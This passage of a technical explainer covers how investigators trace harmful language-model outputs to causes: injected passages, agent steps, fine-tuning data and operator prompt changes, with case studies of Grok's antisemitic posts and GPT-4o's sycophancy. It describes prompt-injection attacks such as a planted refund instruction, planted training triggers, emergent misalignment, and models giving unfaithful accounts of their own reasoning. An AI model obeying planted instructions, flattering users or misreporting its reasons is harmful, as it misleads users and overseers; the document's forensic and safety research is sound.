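### From a high score to a probability of necessity

Dividing the leave-one-out score by the probability of the logged answer with all passages present gives 1 − p0/p1, the lower limit on PN. But this counts only the exact logged text as the harm, which is too narrow to be useful. Suppose that deleting the forum post makes the logged answer a thousand times less likely, but the assistant still recommends mixing bleach with an acid in 36% of runs, down from 40%. The lower limit on PN for the exact text is 0.999, which would make the post seem almost certainly necessary, but the limit for the harmful recommendation is only 0.10.

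TracLLM's refinements make this problem worse. A passage that has a large effect in some combinations gets a high score even if it made no difference in the context the model actually received. This is useful for finding candidate passages, but a but-for test concerns the actual context.

AttnTrace ranks passages by how much attention the model gives them, without removing the suspected passage to see whether the output changes. A model can attend to a passage that repeats what it was going to write anyway, so a high rank doesn't show that the passage caused the output. When the original model is closed, Wang and colleagues suggest running AttnTrace on an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B, but this shows what the open model attends to, not the original. PromptLocate can show that someone planted an instruction, but not whether the instruction changed the output. Evidence of planting may still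 matter a great deal for deciding who is at fault.

The tests also favour these methods. Attackers usually plant text to get an answer the model would otherwise hardly ever give, so p0 is close to zero and the planted text is almost always necessary. A forum post with ordinary bad advice is a harder case, because the model may have learned the same advice in training. TracLLM also returns as many passages as the investigator asks for, even if none of them mattered.

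An investigator could instead delete each passage in turn and measure the harm rate, but an irrelevant passage may then look responsible by chance. Suppose that 200 passages are all irrelevant, the harm rate is 40%, and the investigator draws 20 answers after each deletion. There is about an even chance that at least one deletion will yield two or fewer harmful answers, and that passage would seem to have a PN of at least 0.75. The investigator should therefore use one set of samples to choose the suspect passage and a new set to test it.

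### Single tokens and the model's own explanation

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score individual tokens of the prompt. Their score for a token is

log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown)]

The lower probability is an average over every token in the vocabulary placed in that position, with each token weighted by its probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. This avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline. The ratio inside the logarithm is a relative risk for the exact response.

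However, the average includes the original token, which limits the score. If the model assigns the original token a 90% probability based on the rest of the prompt, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, however much the response depends on that token. In "pour bleach and an acid drain cleaner down the drain", the word "cleaner" may be so predictable that it scores almost nothing. Shilpika and colleagues evaluated eight models on seven prompts, mainly to study the models' stability. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which are easy to obtain only when the investigator runs the model locally.

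Asking the model why it gave its answer would take much less work. *Necessary or Sufficient?*, by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), tests whether such explanations can be trusted. Eight models, four of which were GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning, matched invented clients with financial advisors and, in a separate task, rated the risk of prompts that combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages. Each model also said which three factors had influenced it most.

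The researchers then changed one factor at a time and counted how often the decision changed, which they call the factor's necessity score. For the sufficiency score, they kept that factor, removed or masked the other changeable ones, and counted how often the decision stayed the same. The sufficiency score is not the same as PS. A perfect match between a model's ranking and these scores would give a correlation of 1.

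| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with necessity scores | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation with sufficiency scores | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Answers that omit a factor more necessary than one they name | 58% | 26% |
| Answers that omit a factor more sufficient than one they name | 58% | 9% |

Omission rates are lower in the second task partly because a model that correctly names three of at most four risky passages can omit only one. Even so, the models cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on their ratings. An investigator who relied on these explanations would blame jailbreaks too often.

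When choosing advisors, GPT-5.4 omitted a more sufficient factor in 76% of its answers without reasoning and in 40% with the most reasoning. Its ranking of the factors did not improve as steadily. The results also depended on the baseline. When Pawar and colleagues replaced the top-ranked risky passage with another of the same kind, the rating changed about 31% of the time, compared with 71% when they used a contrasting passage.

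An attacker can also manipulate a model's explanation. In the TracLLM experiments, planted instructions could make a model cite the wrong passages as its sources.

### Redrawing one step of an agent's run

An agent's actions affect what it sees and does later, so the step that carries out the harm is often not the one that led to it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but the agent decided to make it in an earlier step.

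To find the decisive step, Shah's method does the following for each step:

1. Keep all earlier steps as they were in the log.
2. Have the same model choose that step's action again.
3. Let the agent continue from there many times.
4. Compare how often the bad outcome occurs with what happened in the original run, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

Shah chooses the last step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero and calls it the point of commitment. The step with the largest effect may not be the decisive one, because redrawing an earlier step, such as the order lookup, also gives the agent a new chance to decide about the refund. The lookup can therefore seem as important as the decision. Suppose the agent issues the refund in 40% of continuations when either the lookup or the decision is redrawn, but in all of them when the refund call is redrawn. The decision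 is then the point of commitment.

The method found the right step in an artificial three-step system with a known answer. When a failure needs two bad steps together, the method gives each nearly full responsibility, and Shah uses Shapley values to divide that responsibility. The demonstrations use simulated tools because a real refund can't be undone and repeated.

Redrawing a step tests only the effect of chance at that step, because the planted instruction stays in the agent's context every time. If the instruction always succeeds, every continuation ends in a refund, so redrawing finds no effect at any step, even though the instruction was necessary. Mahale makes the more general point that redrawing can't attribute anything to a step whose action never varies. To test an input, the investigator must change it, which Shah's software can also do by replacing a tool's result or editing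 the agent's history.

### Why two rules choose different steps

Mahale compares Shah's rule with another, using an artificial chain of four steps. The second step retrieves a number, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth is a tool call that returns the same number nine times in ten and the other value otherwise. The first and third steps are coin tosses that affect nothing else. The outcome is the average of the retrieved number and the tool call's number. In the logged run both are 1, so the outcome is 1.

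The table gives the average change in the outcome after redrawing each step. Fresh draws resample all later actions with new random numbers, as in Shah's method, while shared draws resample them with their original random numbers. The direct effect is the change when all later actions stay as logged.

| Step | Fresh draws | Shared draws | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unused coin toss | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
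| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. Unused coin toss | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh draws, the first coin toss has the same effect as the retrieval. Redrawing it also redraws the retrieval, so the outcome averages one half in both cases. Mahale proves that this happens in every run of the chain, so more samples would not help. With shared draws, redrawing an unused coin toss changes nothing, so its effect is correctly zero.

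But shared draws can also give the retrieval an effect of exactly zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call's random number makes the call output the reverse of the retrieved number. One of these two numbers is then 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is one half whatever the retrieval returns. If the tool call keeps its logged output instead, redrawing the retrieval changes the outcome by 0.25 on average. With shared draws, the retrieval's effect through the tool call cancels this direct effect.

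Exact cancellation requires the two numbers to count equally. Mahale tried five other weightings and never got an exact zero for the retrieval. Partial cancellation is easier to imagine in practice. For example, a retrieved document might support approving a loan but also cause a later check to raise an alarm. An investigator who finds no total effect should also measure the direct effect before ruling out a step. But direct effects can depend on combinations that rarely occur. In this chain, if the retrieved number changes, the tool call would produce its logged number only one time in ten.

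Mahale applied both rules to 60 runs of the chain. The point of commitment was the tool call in every run, but the retrieval had the largest shared-draw effect in 52. Mahale treats neither result as an error, because the rules measure different things. The point of commitment is the last place where another choice could still have changed the outcome, so it suggests where to put a final check. The largest shared-draw effect shows whose action made the difference, which is more useful for finding where bad content entered the system. Anyone who reports "the step that caused the failure" should state which of these they mean.

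### How often do models find the decisive step?

Many developers give a language model the log of a failed run and ask what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test of this, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to find the agent and step responsible for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, assuming the later steps are corrected to match. The best method in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

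Newer models do much better on the same test. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that the best model found the right step in 52% of short runs (nine steps on average). The best result on longer runs (29 steps on average) was 39%, but that is only 11 correct out of what appear to be 28 runs.

Small models' internal activity may contain more information about which step was responsible than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The classifier found the right step in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best of three ways of prompting the model. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained a network on a model's internal states, and improved on the best earlier method they tested by about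 6 percentage points on the short runs and 9 on the long ones.

Accuracy falls again on very long runs. *LongRCA Bench*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, the agent took at least 48 more steps after the decisive error. The best existing method found the exact step in 13% of cases using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A new method, which checks whether an error was already present in earlier instructions, found it in 24%.

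People have trouble with this task too, which makes the scores harder to interpret. When two annotators independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later resolved the disagreements. In Who&When, the three annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They applied the counterfactual definition of a decisive error by reading logs, without rerunning the systems.

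Some high scores mostly reflect how the labels were made. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the data they tested. In their own collection of customer-service failures, the agent had usually just given up, and the convention was to label the point where it gave up. They used replay to look for an action after which the task could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

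For most of the failures, then, there was no single step after which success became impossible. This may be less common with harmful outputs, which usually involve something the agent did. But an investigator should consider that there may be no such step before asking a model to name one, because the model will probably name one even if none exists.

### Scoring a diagnosis by replay

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does not use labels. A model reads the log of a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The test restores the simulated office to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It then repeats this with the agent's original action, as a placebo, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help.

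causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Thirteen recent models diagnosed 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51 percentage points, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. Always choosing the last step lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 45 points to 28. Agreement with other models was an unreliable guide. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models chose most often, the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth in causal repair.

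Causal repair scores an action as p1 − p0, where p1 is the failure rate with the original action and p0 is the failure rate with the replacement. Dividing this score by p1 gives the lower limit on PN for the original action. Below are three of the diagnoses from a case in which an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries.

| Proposed change | Failures with the original action | Failures with the new action | Lower limit on PN |
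|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The first two changes both seem to repair the run, so at least two of the agent's actions were probably necessary for the failure. But with only five continuations, these limits are rough. Even if none of the five fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 52%.

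An effective repair may also be far from the source of the problem. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy at step 5 or correcting the refund at step 40 would score well. The replay therefore shows that a particular replacement would probably have prevented the failure, but not where the failure began.

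### Checking that the restored run is the same run

All of these replays assume that the restored system behaves as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers rarely measure this. They built a test system that used a fixed set of instructions in place of a language model and whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 of its states and ran several copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

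The saved states had left out the current position in the random number stream. Once the researchers restored it, all the copies matched the original. The final grade never differed, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. It is unclear how much such differences would affect a real model. Still, an investigator who first replays the unmodified run, as Mahale recommends, should compare the copies with the original, because comparing them with each other can't reveal an error they all share.

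*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) collects 220 failed runs, with complete records and systems that can still be run, which makes such checks more practical. In many real cases, investigators have only the conversation log.

The restored state also determines what a replay can measure. Suppose an agent reads a false memo, cancels an order because of it, and then writes the customer a misleading email. If the investigator deletes the memo from the agent's history just before the email, the order is still cancelled, so the replay measures only the memo's direct influence on the email. To measure the memo's full effect, the investigator has to restart the run before the agent reads it.

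## How can a harmful output be traced to a fine-tune or an operator's change?

Sometimes the suspected cause does not appear in the log. A developer may have fine-tuned the model on bad data months before the conversation, or an operator may have changed the system prompt the night before. An investigator can't test such a change by deleting a passage from one conversation, but can usually test a whole fine-tune or a new system prompt by running the old version alongside the new one. A single training example is much harder to test, because nobody has a copy of the model trained on everything except that example.

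### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security vulnerabilities. The models then gave toxic answers to general questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

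In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report rates that can be used in the bounds. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, ten times each. The questions ranged from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out burning oil. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers rose from under 5% before the fine-tune to about 45% after it.

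With p1 at 0.45 and p0 at no more than 0.05, the probability of necessity (PN) is at least 1 − 0.05/0.45, or 0.89. So the fine-tune was necessary for at least 89% of the misaligned answers. Training randomness doesn't affect this comparison, because both models already exist and the investigator only samples from them. But the rates are averages over 44 questions, so a single disputed answer needs its own test, which compares the two models on the prompt that produced it.

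The original model is only one possible baseline. Fine-tuning of any kind might weaken a model's safety training, in which case the bad advice would not be the reason for the change. Suppose that fine-tuning on good career advice had produced 30% misaligned answers. The lower limit on PN would still be 0.89 for the fine-tune, but only 0.33 for the badness of the advice. In fact, OpenAI found that training on correct answers does not cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues also found no such effect from secure code or from insecure code framed as educational. The educational dataset and the original insecure-code dataset both contain vulnerable code, so the difference in results comes from how the examples present it.

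The effect of harmful training examples also depends on the rest of the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six fine-tunes on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice, all with ordinary chat data mixed in. Only one model became noticeably misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time, and the paper suggests that the chat data suppressed the effect in the others. A developer who trained on bad advice alone might therefore have avoided the harm either by removing the advice or by adding ordinary conversations. For the same reason, an investigator can't apply a published harm rate to a different fine-tune, even one that used similar examples.

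### Removing one training example

The direct test of a training example is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the example and comparing the results:

influence of an example = measurement on the model trained with it − measurement on the model trained without it

One could measure the harm rate for a particular request. However, training involves chance, because the computer usually shuffles the examples and may start from random weights, so two models trained on identical data can behave differently.

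*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how large these differences can be. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, to plant a habit in a small Qwen model. Training rewarded the model for writing the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". Three training runs with identical settings produced the habit in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts.

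The first of these models had a harm rate of 1.0 and the second had a rate of 0.4, with no change to the data between runs. If an investigator had retrained the first model without a suspected example and seen the same drop, it would seem to show that PN is 0.6, even though variation between runs could explain it. If training runs generally vary this much, an investigator would need about 280 runs with the example and 280 without it to measure the average difference to within 5 percentage points.

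In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose treating each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and asking how removing an example changes that distribution. If we measure the harm rate, the change in its average over training runs is p1 − p0, where both rates now include randomness from training as well as sampling. Dividing this change by p1 gives the lower limit on PN, as usual.

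A training example can also change how much models vary between training runs while hardly changing their average prediction. In a small test by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, but removing a different one greatly increased the disagreement between models. A developer would care about this because greater variation could mean that an occasional training run produces a very harmful model.

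### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining a large model hundreds of times is rarely practical, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result from a model they have already trained. The method imagines giving one example slightly less weight in training, calculates how the model's behaviour would respond, and extrapolates to removing the example completely:

estimated influence = g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_example

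- g_example is the gradient of the training loss for the example, which shows how learning from it would change the model's weights.
- g_output shows how the measured behaviour responds to small changes in those weights.
- H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss over all the training data. Its inverse allows for the fact that the other examples hold some weights in place more firmly than others.

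The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that training finds a single best set of weights, which is unrealistic for language models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions can also be derived under weaker assumptions, as an approximation to tracing a training example's effect through a long training run.

But the estimate may measure something slightly different from the effect of retraining without the example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites work by Bae and colleagues showing that practical influence calculations track a "proximal" response, which is roughly how the finished model would change if it unlearned the example while staying close to its current state. A but-for test concerns a model that never saw the example, which might have developed differently from the start. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own training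 data, so removing one early answer can change the later answers it learns from. An estimate based on the recorded data misses this.

The scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the example. *f-INE* (2025) found that several common methods give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes.

### How well do the estimates match retraining?

In an unusually thorough leave-one-out test, Li, Le and colleagues (2026, *LoRIF*) trained GPT2-small, an old model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 passages of text. They then retrained it 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and repeated the whole procedure with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. For each of 487 test passages, they compared the estimated effects of the 50 removals with the measured ones. The average rank correlation was 0.36 for an earlier method and 0.40 for their own.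 A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the removals in exactly the right order.

These estimates are better than guessing, but an investigator could easily blame the wrong example. The experiment was also small, and it measured how well the model predicted ordinary text, so the results may differ for harmful answers from large models.

Most evaluations remove many examples at once, which has a larger effect and is easier to measure. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained GPT-2 on random halves of a dataset and obtained a correlation of 0.464 with one leading method. They also show how training noise lowers such scores:

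measured correlation = correlation without noise / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of data, and R is the number of models trained on each subset. For an image classifier in the paper's experiments, λ was 3.43, so with one model per subset, even a perfect method would score less than 0.48.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues similarly attribute much of the poor agreement with leave-one-out tests to noise, writing that leave-one-out "is not broken, just noisy". But noise can't be the main explanation for the GPT-2 result, where λ was only 0.39 and Vary and colleagues trained five models per subset. Correcting for noise would raise the score only from 0.46 to about 0.48, so most of the remaining error must come from the estimates. Noise probably matters more for a single example, even after averaging over 50 seeds as Li and colleagues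 did, because the effect is much smaller and λ much larger.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. They ask how one specific model would have turned out with different data, rather than how a newly trained model would behave on average. They calculate the influence function exactly by working backwards through every training step. When they removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, the predicted and actual results had a correlation of 0.97, while two leading methods did no better than guessing.

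This is the most promising approach for a dispute about one deployed model, but tracing a single output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The training procedure must also be "smooth", meaning that small changes in how heavily training examples are weighted have predictable effects. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard procedures are not smooth and need adjusting. The predictions become less accurate as more data are removed.

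With the randomness fixed, even an exact answer about "this model" depends on a convention for what else stays the same, as it did when replaying a sampler's draws. If an investigator deletes one training example, the remaining examples could stay in their original batches, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, or the later ones could each move up one place. Both procedures use the same random seed, but they can produce different models.

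### Why one bad example may make almost no difference

A fine-tune can be necessary for nearly every harmful answer even if no single training example was. Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo without various parts of the bad career advice, using 12 combinations of starting weights and data order for each version. The ranges in this table follow from their approximate rates.

| What the investigator removes | Misaligned answers without it | Range for PN of the removed part |
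|---|---|---|
| The whole fine-tune | under 5% | 0.89 to 1 |
| A random 20% of the examples | about 45% | 0 to 1 |
| The 20% with the highest influence scores | about 40% | 0.11 to 1 |
| The 20% with the lowest influence scores | almost 55% | 0 to 1 |

Removing 1,180 examples at random barely changed the rate, because the remaining examples had much the same training effect. In a separate test, training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. The full set therefore contained about 20 batches of that size, each of which could produce roughly the full effect, and deleting any one example leaves at least 19 of them intact. If removing 1,180 examples changes the harm rate by one percentage point, the average effect per example is less than a thousandth of a point, far too small to detect by retraining.

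Still, some examples had more effect than others. Training on the most influential 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, compared with about 20% for the least influential 5%. The last row of the table also shows that monotonicity fails for some groups of examples. Every example contained bad advice, but including the least influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate by almost 10 percentage points, so those examples must have prevented some harmful answers.

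An investigator also can't find the important examples by looking for the most shocking ones. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of examples that a safety classifier scored as most harmful, the misalignment rate did not change significantly. Influence scores from other models were generally less useful than OLMo's own. *Concept Influence* (2026) also ranks fine-tuning examples and checks the ranking by retraining, and finds that examples of the same type can differ in how much misalignment they cause. Such tests validate the scores for groups of examples, but Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the true effect of any single example.

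Nautiyal's experiment shows the same difference between groups and individual examples. In an earlier version of the setup, removing all the specially rewarded answers reduced the planted habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers changed nothing. In the first run, the model wrote the nonsense word in every test after training on the rewarded answers, and in about 65% of tests after training without them. Since p1 was 1, PN is a single value, 0.35, which is low because a brief earlier round of training had already taught the model most of the habit.

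But influence methods couldn't reliably identify which individual answers carried the habit. Their scores for telling these answers from others were 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three main runs, where 0.5 is chance. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the second model, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Much of the methods' apparent success at finding the right training steps came from the size of the gradients. Ranking by gradient size alone, with no information about the habit, matched or beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs.

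Testing a group of examples, such as everything from one supplier, is therefore usually more informative than looking for a single example that caused the harmful output. As with suspect passages, the investigator should not use the same results to choose the group and to test it.

### What xAI reported about Grok

Testing a change to a system prompt requires no retraining. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, wrote antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update on July 7 had added outdated instructions to the system, and they stayed live for 16 hours. One, quoted by eWeek, read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others instructed Grok to match the tone and language of users' posts.

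xAI also said that it had run ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes, to find the lines responsible. This is a suitable method, but xAI's statement did not include the harm rates with and without those lines, so outsiders cannot calculate a range for PN. It also didn't say how Grok would have answered each disputed post under the old instructions.

Comparing Grok's posts before and after the update would be a poor substitute. Suppose harmful replies rise from 1 in 10,000 before the update to 20 in 10,000 after it. The lower limit on PN then seems to be 0.95. But once people notice that a chatbot is misbehaving, many will try to provoke it. If the old version would have given 10 harmful replies per 10,000 to these more provocative posts, the lower limit is only 0.5. Replaying the actual posts with both sets of instructions removes this confounding.

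The instruction to match users' tone also means that an extremist post and the instruction could both be but-for causes of the same reply.

Two months earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt. xAI blamed the same change for an answer in which Grok questioned how many Jews were killed in the Holocaust. The second claim needs its own test, because PN could be quite different for the Holocaust answer than for the white genocide remarks.

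### What OpenAI reported about sycophancy

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous model the next day.

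Before the release, OpenAI had run standard evaluations and safety tests, asked experts to try the model, and carried out an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version. An A/B test can fairly compare two models, but this one measured things like thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Users often like being agreed with, so sycophancy could even have improved the A/B test scores. Some experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because the users in the test had responded well.

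OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes might have contributed, including a new reward based on users' ratings and changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each had seemed beneficial when tested separately. Adding one change at a time to the old model can show whether that change is enough to cause harm, but it can miss harm that appears only in combination. To find out whether a change was necessary, OpenAI would have to train the full update without it. For three changes, this means comparing the full update with three versions that each omit one change, and training every version several times to allow for chance. OpenAI's account doesn't report such a test.

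Restoring the old model reversed all the changes at once, so any improvement would be evidence about the whole update, not about the new reward or any other single part. The prompt change the night before had already reduced some of the sycophancy, which makes even this comparison less clear.

The account also gives no sycophancy rate for either model, and the old model could have flattered some users too. But OpenAI still had both versions, so it could have sampled each many times on any disputed conversation. Both would need the same saved memories about the user, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

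## What if several inputs would each have produced the harm?

A but-for test can clear every input that contributed to a harm. Suppose two attackers each plant a forum post telling people to mix bleach with an acid drain cleaner, and the household assistant's search tool returns both. An investigator samples the model with every combination of posts and measures these hypothetical rates.

| Posts in the prompt | Harm rate |
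|---|---|
| Both | 0.99 |
| Either one alone | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.001 |

To test one post, the investigator compares 0.99 with 0.90, the rate when only the other post remains. The probability of necessity (PN) is between 0.09 and 0.10 for each post. But if the investigator removes both posts, p0 is 0.001 and PN is at least 0.998. Each attacker could correctly say that the answer would probably have been harmful without their post, even though the two posts together almost certainly caused the harm.

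More samples would not help, because the range is already narrow. The difficulty lies in the but-for test itself.

### Four ways that inputs combine

A harm is overdetermined when two or more factors were each enough to produce it by itself. If neither post ever prevents harm, the bounds that Luo and colleagues use for two risk factors imply that 82% to 91% of the harmful runs are overdetermined. Other combinations of inputs need different treatment. The table leaves out randomness, so every PN is 0 or 1.

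| Pattern | Example | PN of each factor |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | The model reads both posts, and either would have been enough. | 0 and 0 |
| Pre-emption | An agent opens one post and gives the advice. Without that post, it would have opened the other. | 0 and 0 |
| Joint necessity | The model gives the advice only if it has both a post and the gruff plumber prompt. | 1 and 1 |
| Omission | The model reads a post, and a filter that would have blocked the answer was never switched on. | 1 for the post, 1 for the missing filter |

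PN is the same for overdetermination and pre-emption, although the unopened post in the second example did nothing. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example of pre-emption from earlier work, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but her throw is plainly the cause.

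An investigator who considers omissions also needs a rule about which safeguards someone was supposed to provide, because many absent safeguards would have prevented any given harm.

### The NESS test

Lawyers have long discussed the case of two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either fire alone would have destroyed it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, defend a test that counts both fires as causes. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means that it belonged to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough for the harm, but would not have been enough without it. Wright named the test in 1985, building on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and Puppe had independently reached a similar account in German law.

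In an overdetermined run, the first post, the user's request, the model and its random draws are together sufficient for the harm, even without the second post. That set would not be sufficient without the first post, so the first post is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second post is also a cause.

The test also handles pre-emption, because every condition in the set must have occurred. Wright and Puppe describe a victim who drinks poison that would certainly have killed her, but is beheaded before it takes effect. The poison is not a cause of her death, because the process of death by poisoning was never completed. Similarly, a post the agent never opened is not a cause, because its sufficient set would include the agent reading it.

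Wright and Puppe disagree about weaker contributions. Suppose one post is just strong enough to produce the harm alone, and the other is half as strong. Wright would count the weaker post as a cause, because it completes a sufficient set if we describe the stronger one only as "at least half of what was needed". Puppe would not, because only the stronger post was enough by itself. Sampling can't settle the disagreement, because the harm rates are the same on either view.

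Wright and Puppe also reject saving the but-for test by describing the injury in more detail, such as "destruction by two fires", so that each fire becomes necessary for it. Doing so assumes that both fires were causes, which is what the test is supposed to establish. The same approach would make the victim's hat a cause of "the death of a person wearing a hat". An investigator would make the same mistake by narrowing the harm criterion to the exact text of an answer.

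The other approach is to test the competing causes as a group. The pair of posts has a PN of 0.998, but this doesn't show that both posts contributed. Removing a harmless gardening article along with them would give much the same figure, and the figure would also be high if one of the posts had never been opened.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more formal test, which Halpern revised in 2015. Under the modified definition, a factor or group of factors is an actual cause of a harm if:

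1. The factors and the harm both occurred.
2. Changing the factors would have prevented the harm, if we hold some chosen set of other facts at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

In the pre-emption example, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the agent never opened the second post. Removing the first post then prevents the harm, so that post is a cause. In a replay, the investigator would delete the first post and block access to the second.

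When the model actually read both posts, holding facts fixed doesn't make either one a cause alone, because removing one still leaves the other. Removing both prevents the harm, so the pair is a cause and each post is "part of a cause". The third condition excludes the gardening article. Earlier versions of the definition let the investigator imagine that the second post was absent, so each post counted as a cause by itself. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which an earlier version agrees with a form of the NESS test.

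The verdict depends on how the investigator models the events. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which causal model describes the world better. That argument can be hard to settle with language models. Two posts in the same prompt look like overdetermination, but the language model may have relied on one and ignored the other, which would be closer to pre-emption, and the conversation log would be identical in both cases.

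### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no verdict into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so N is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

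In an overdetermined run, either post becomes decisive after one change, removing the other post, so each has a degree of one half. With ten such posts, each would have a degree of one tenth. We don't know which runs are overdetermined, but averaging over all the possibilities gives each post an expected degree of 0.50 to 0.54, assuming neither post ever prevents harm.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. They average how much a factor adds when the factors are introduced in every possible order. For two posts, A and B:

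Shapley value of A = ½ × [rate(A) − rate(neither)] + ½ × [rate(A and B) − rate(B)]

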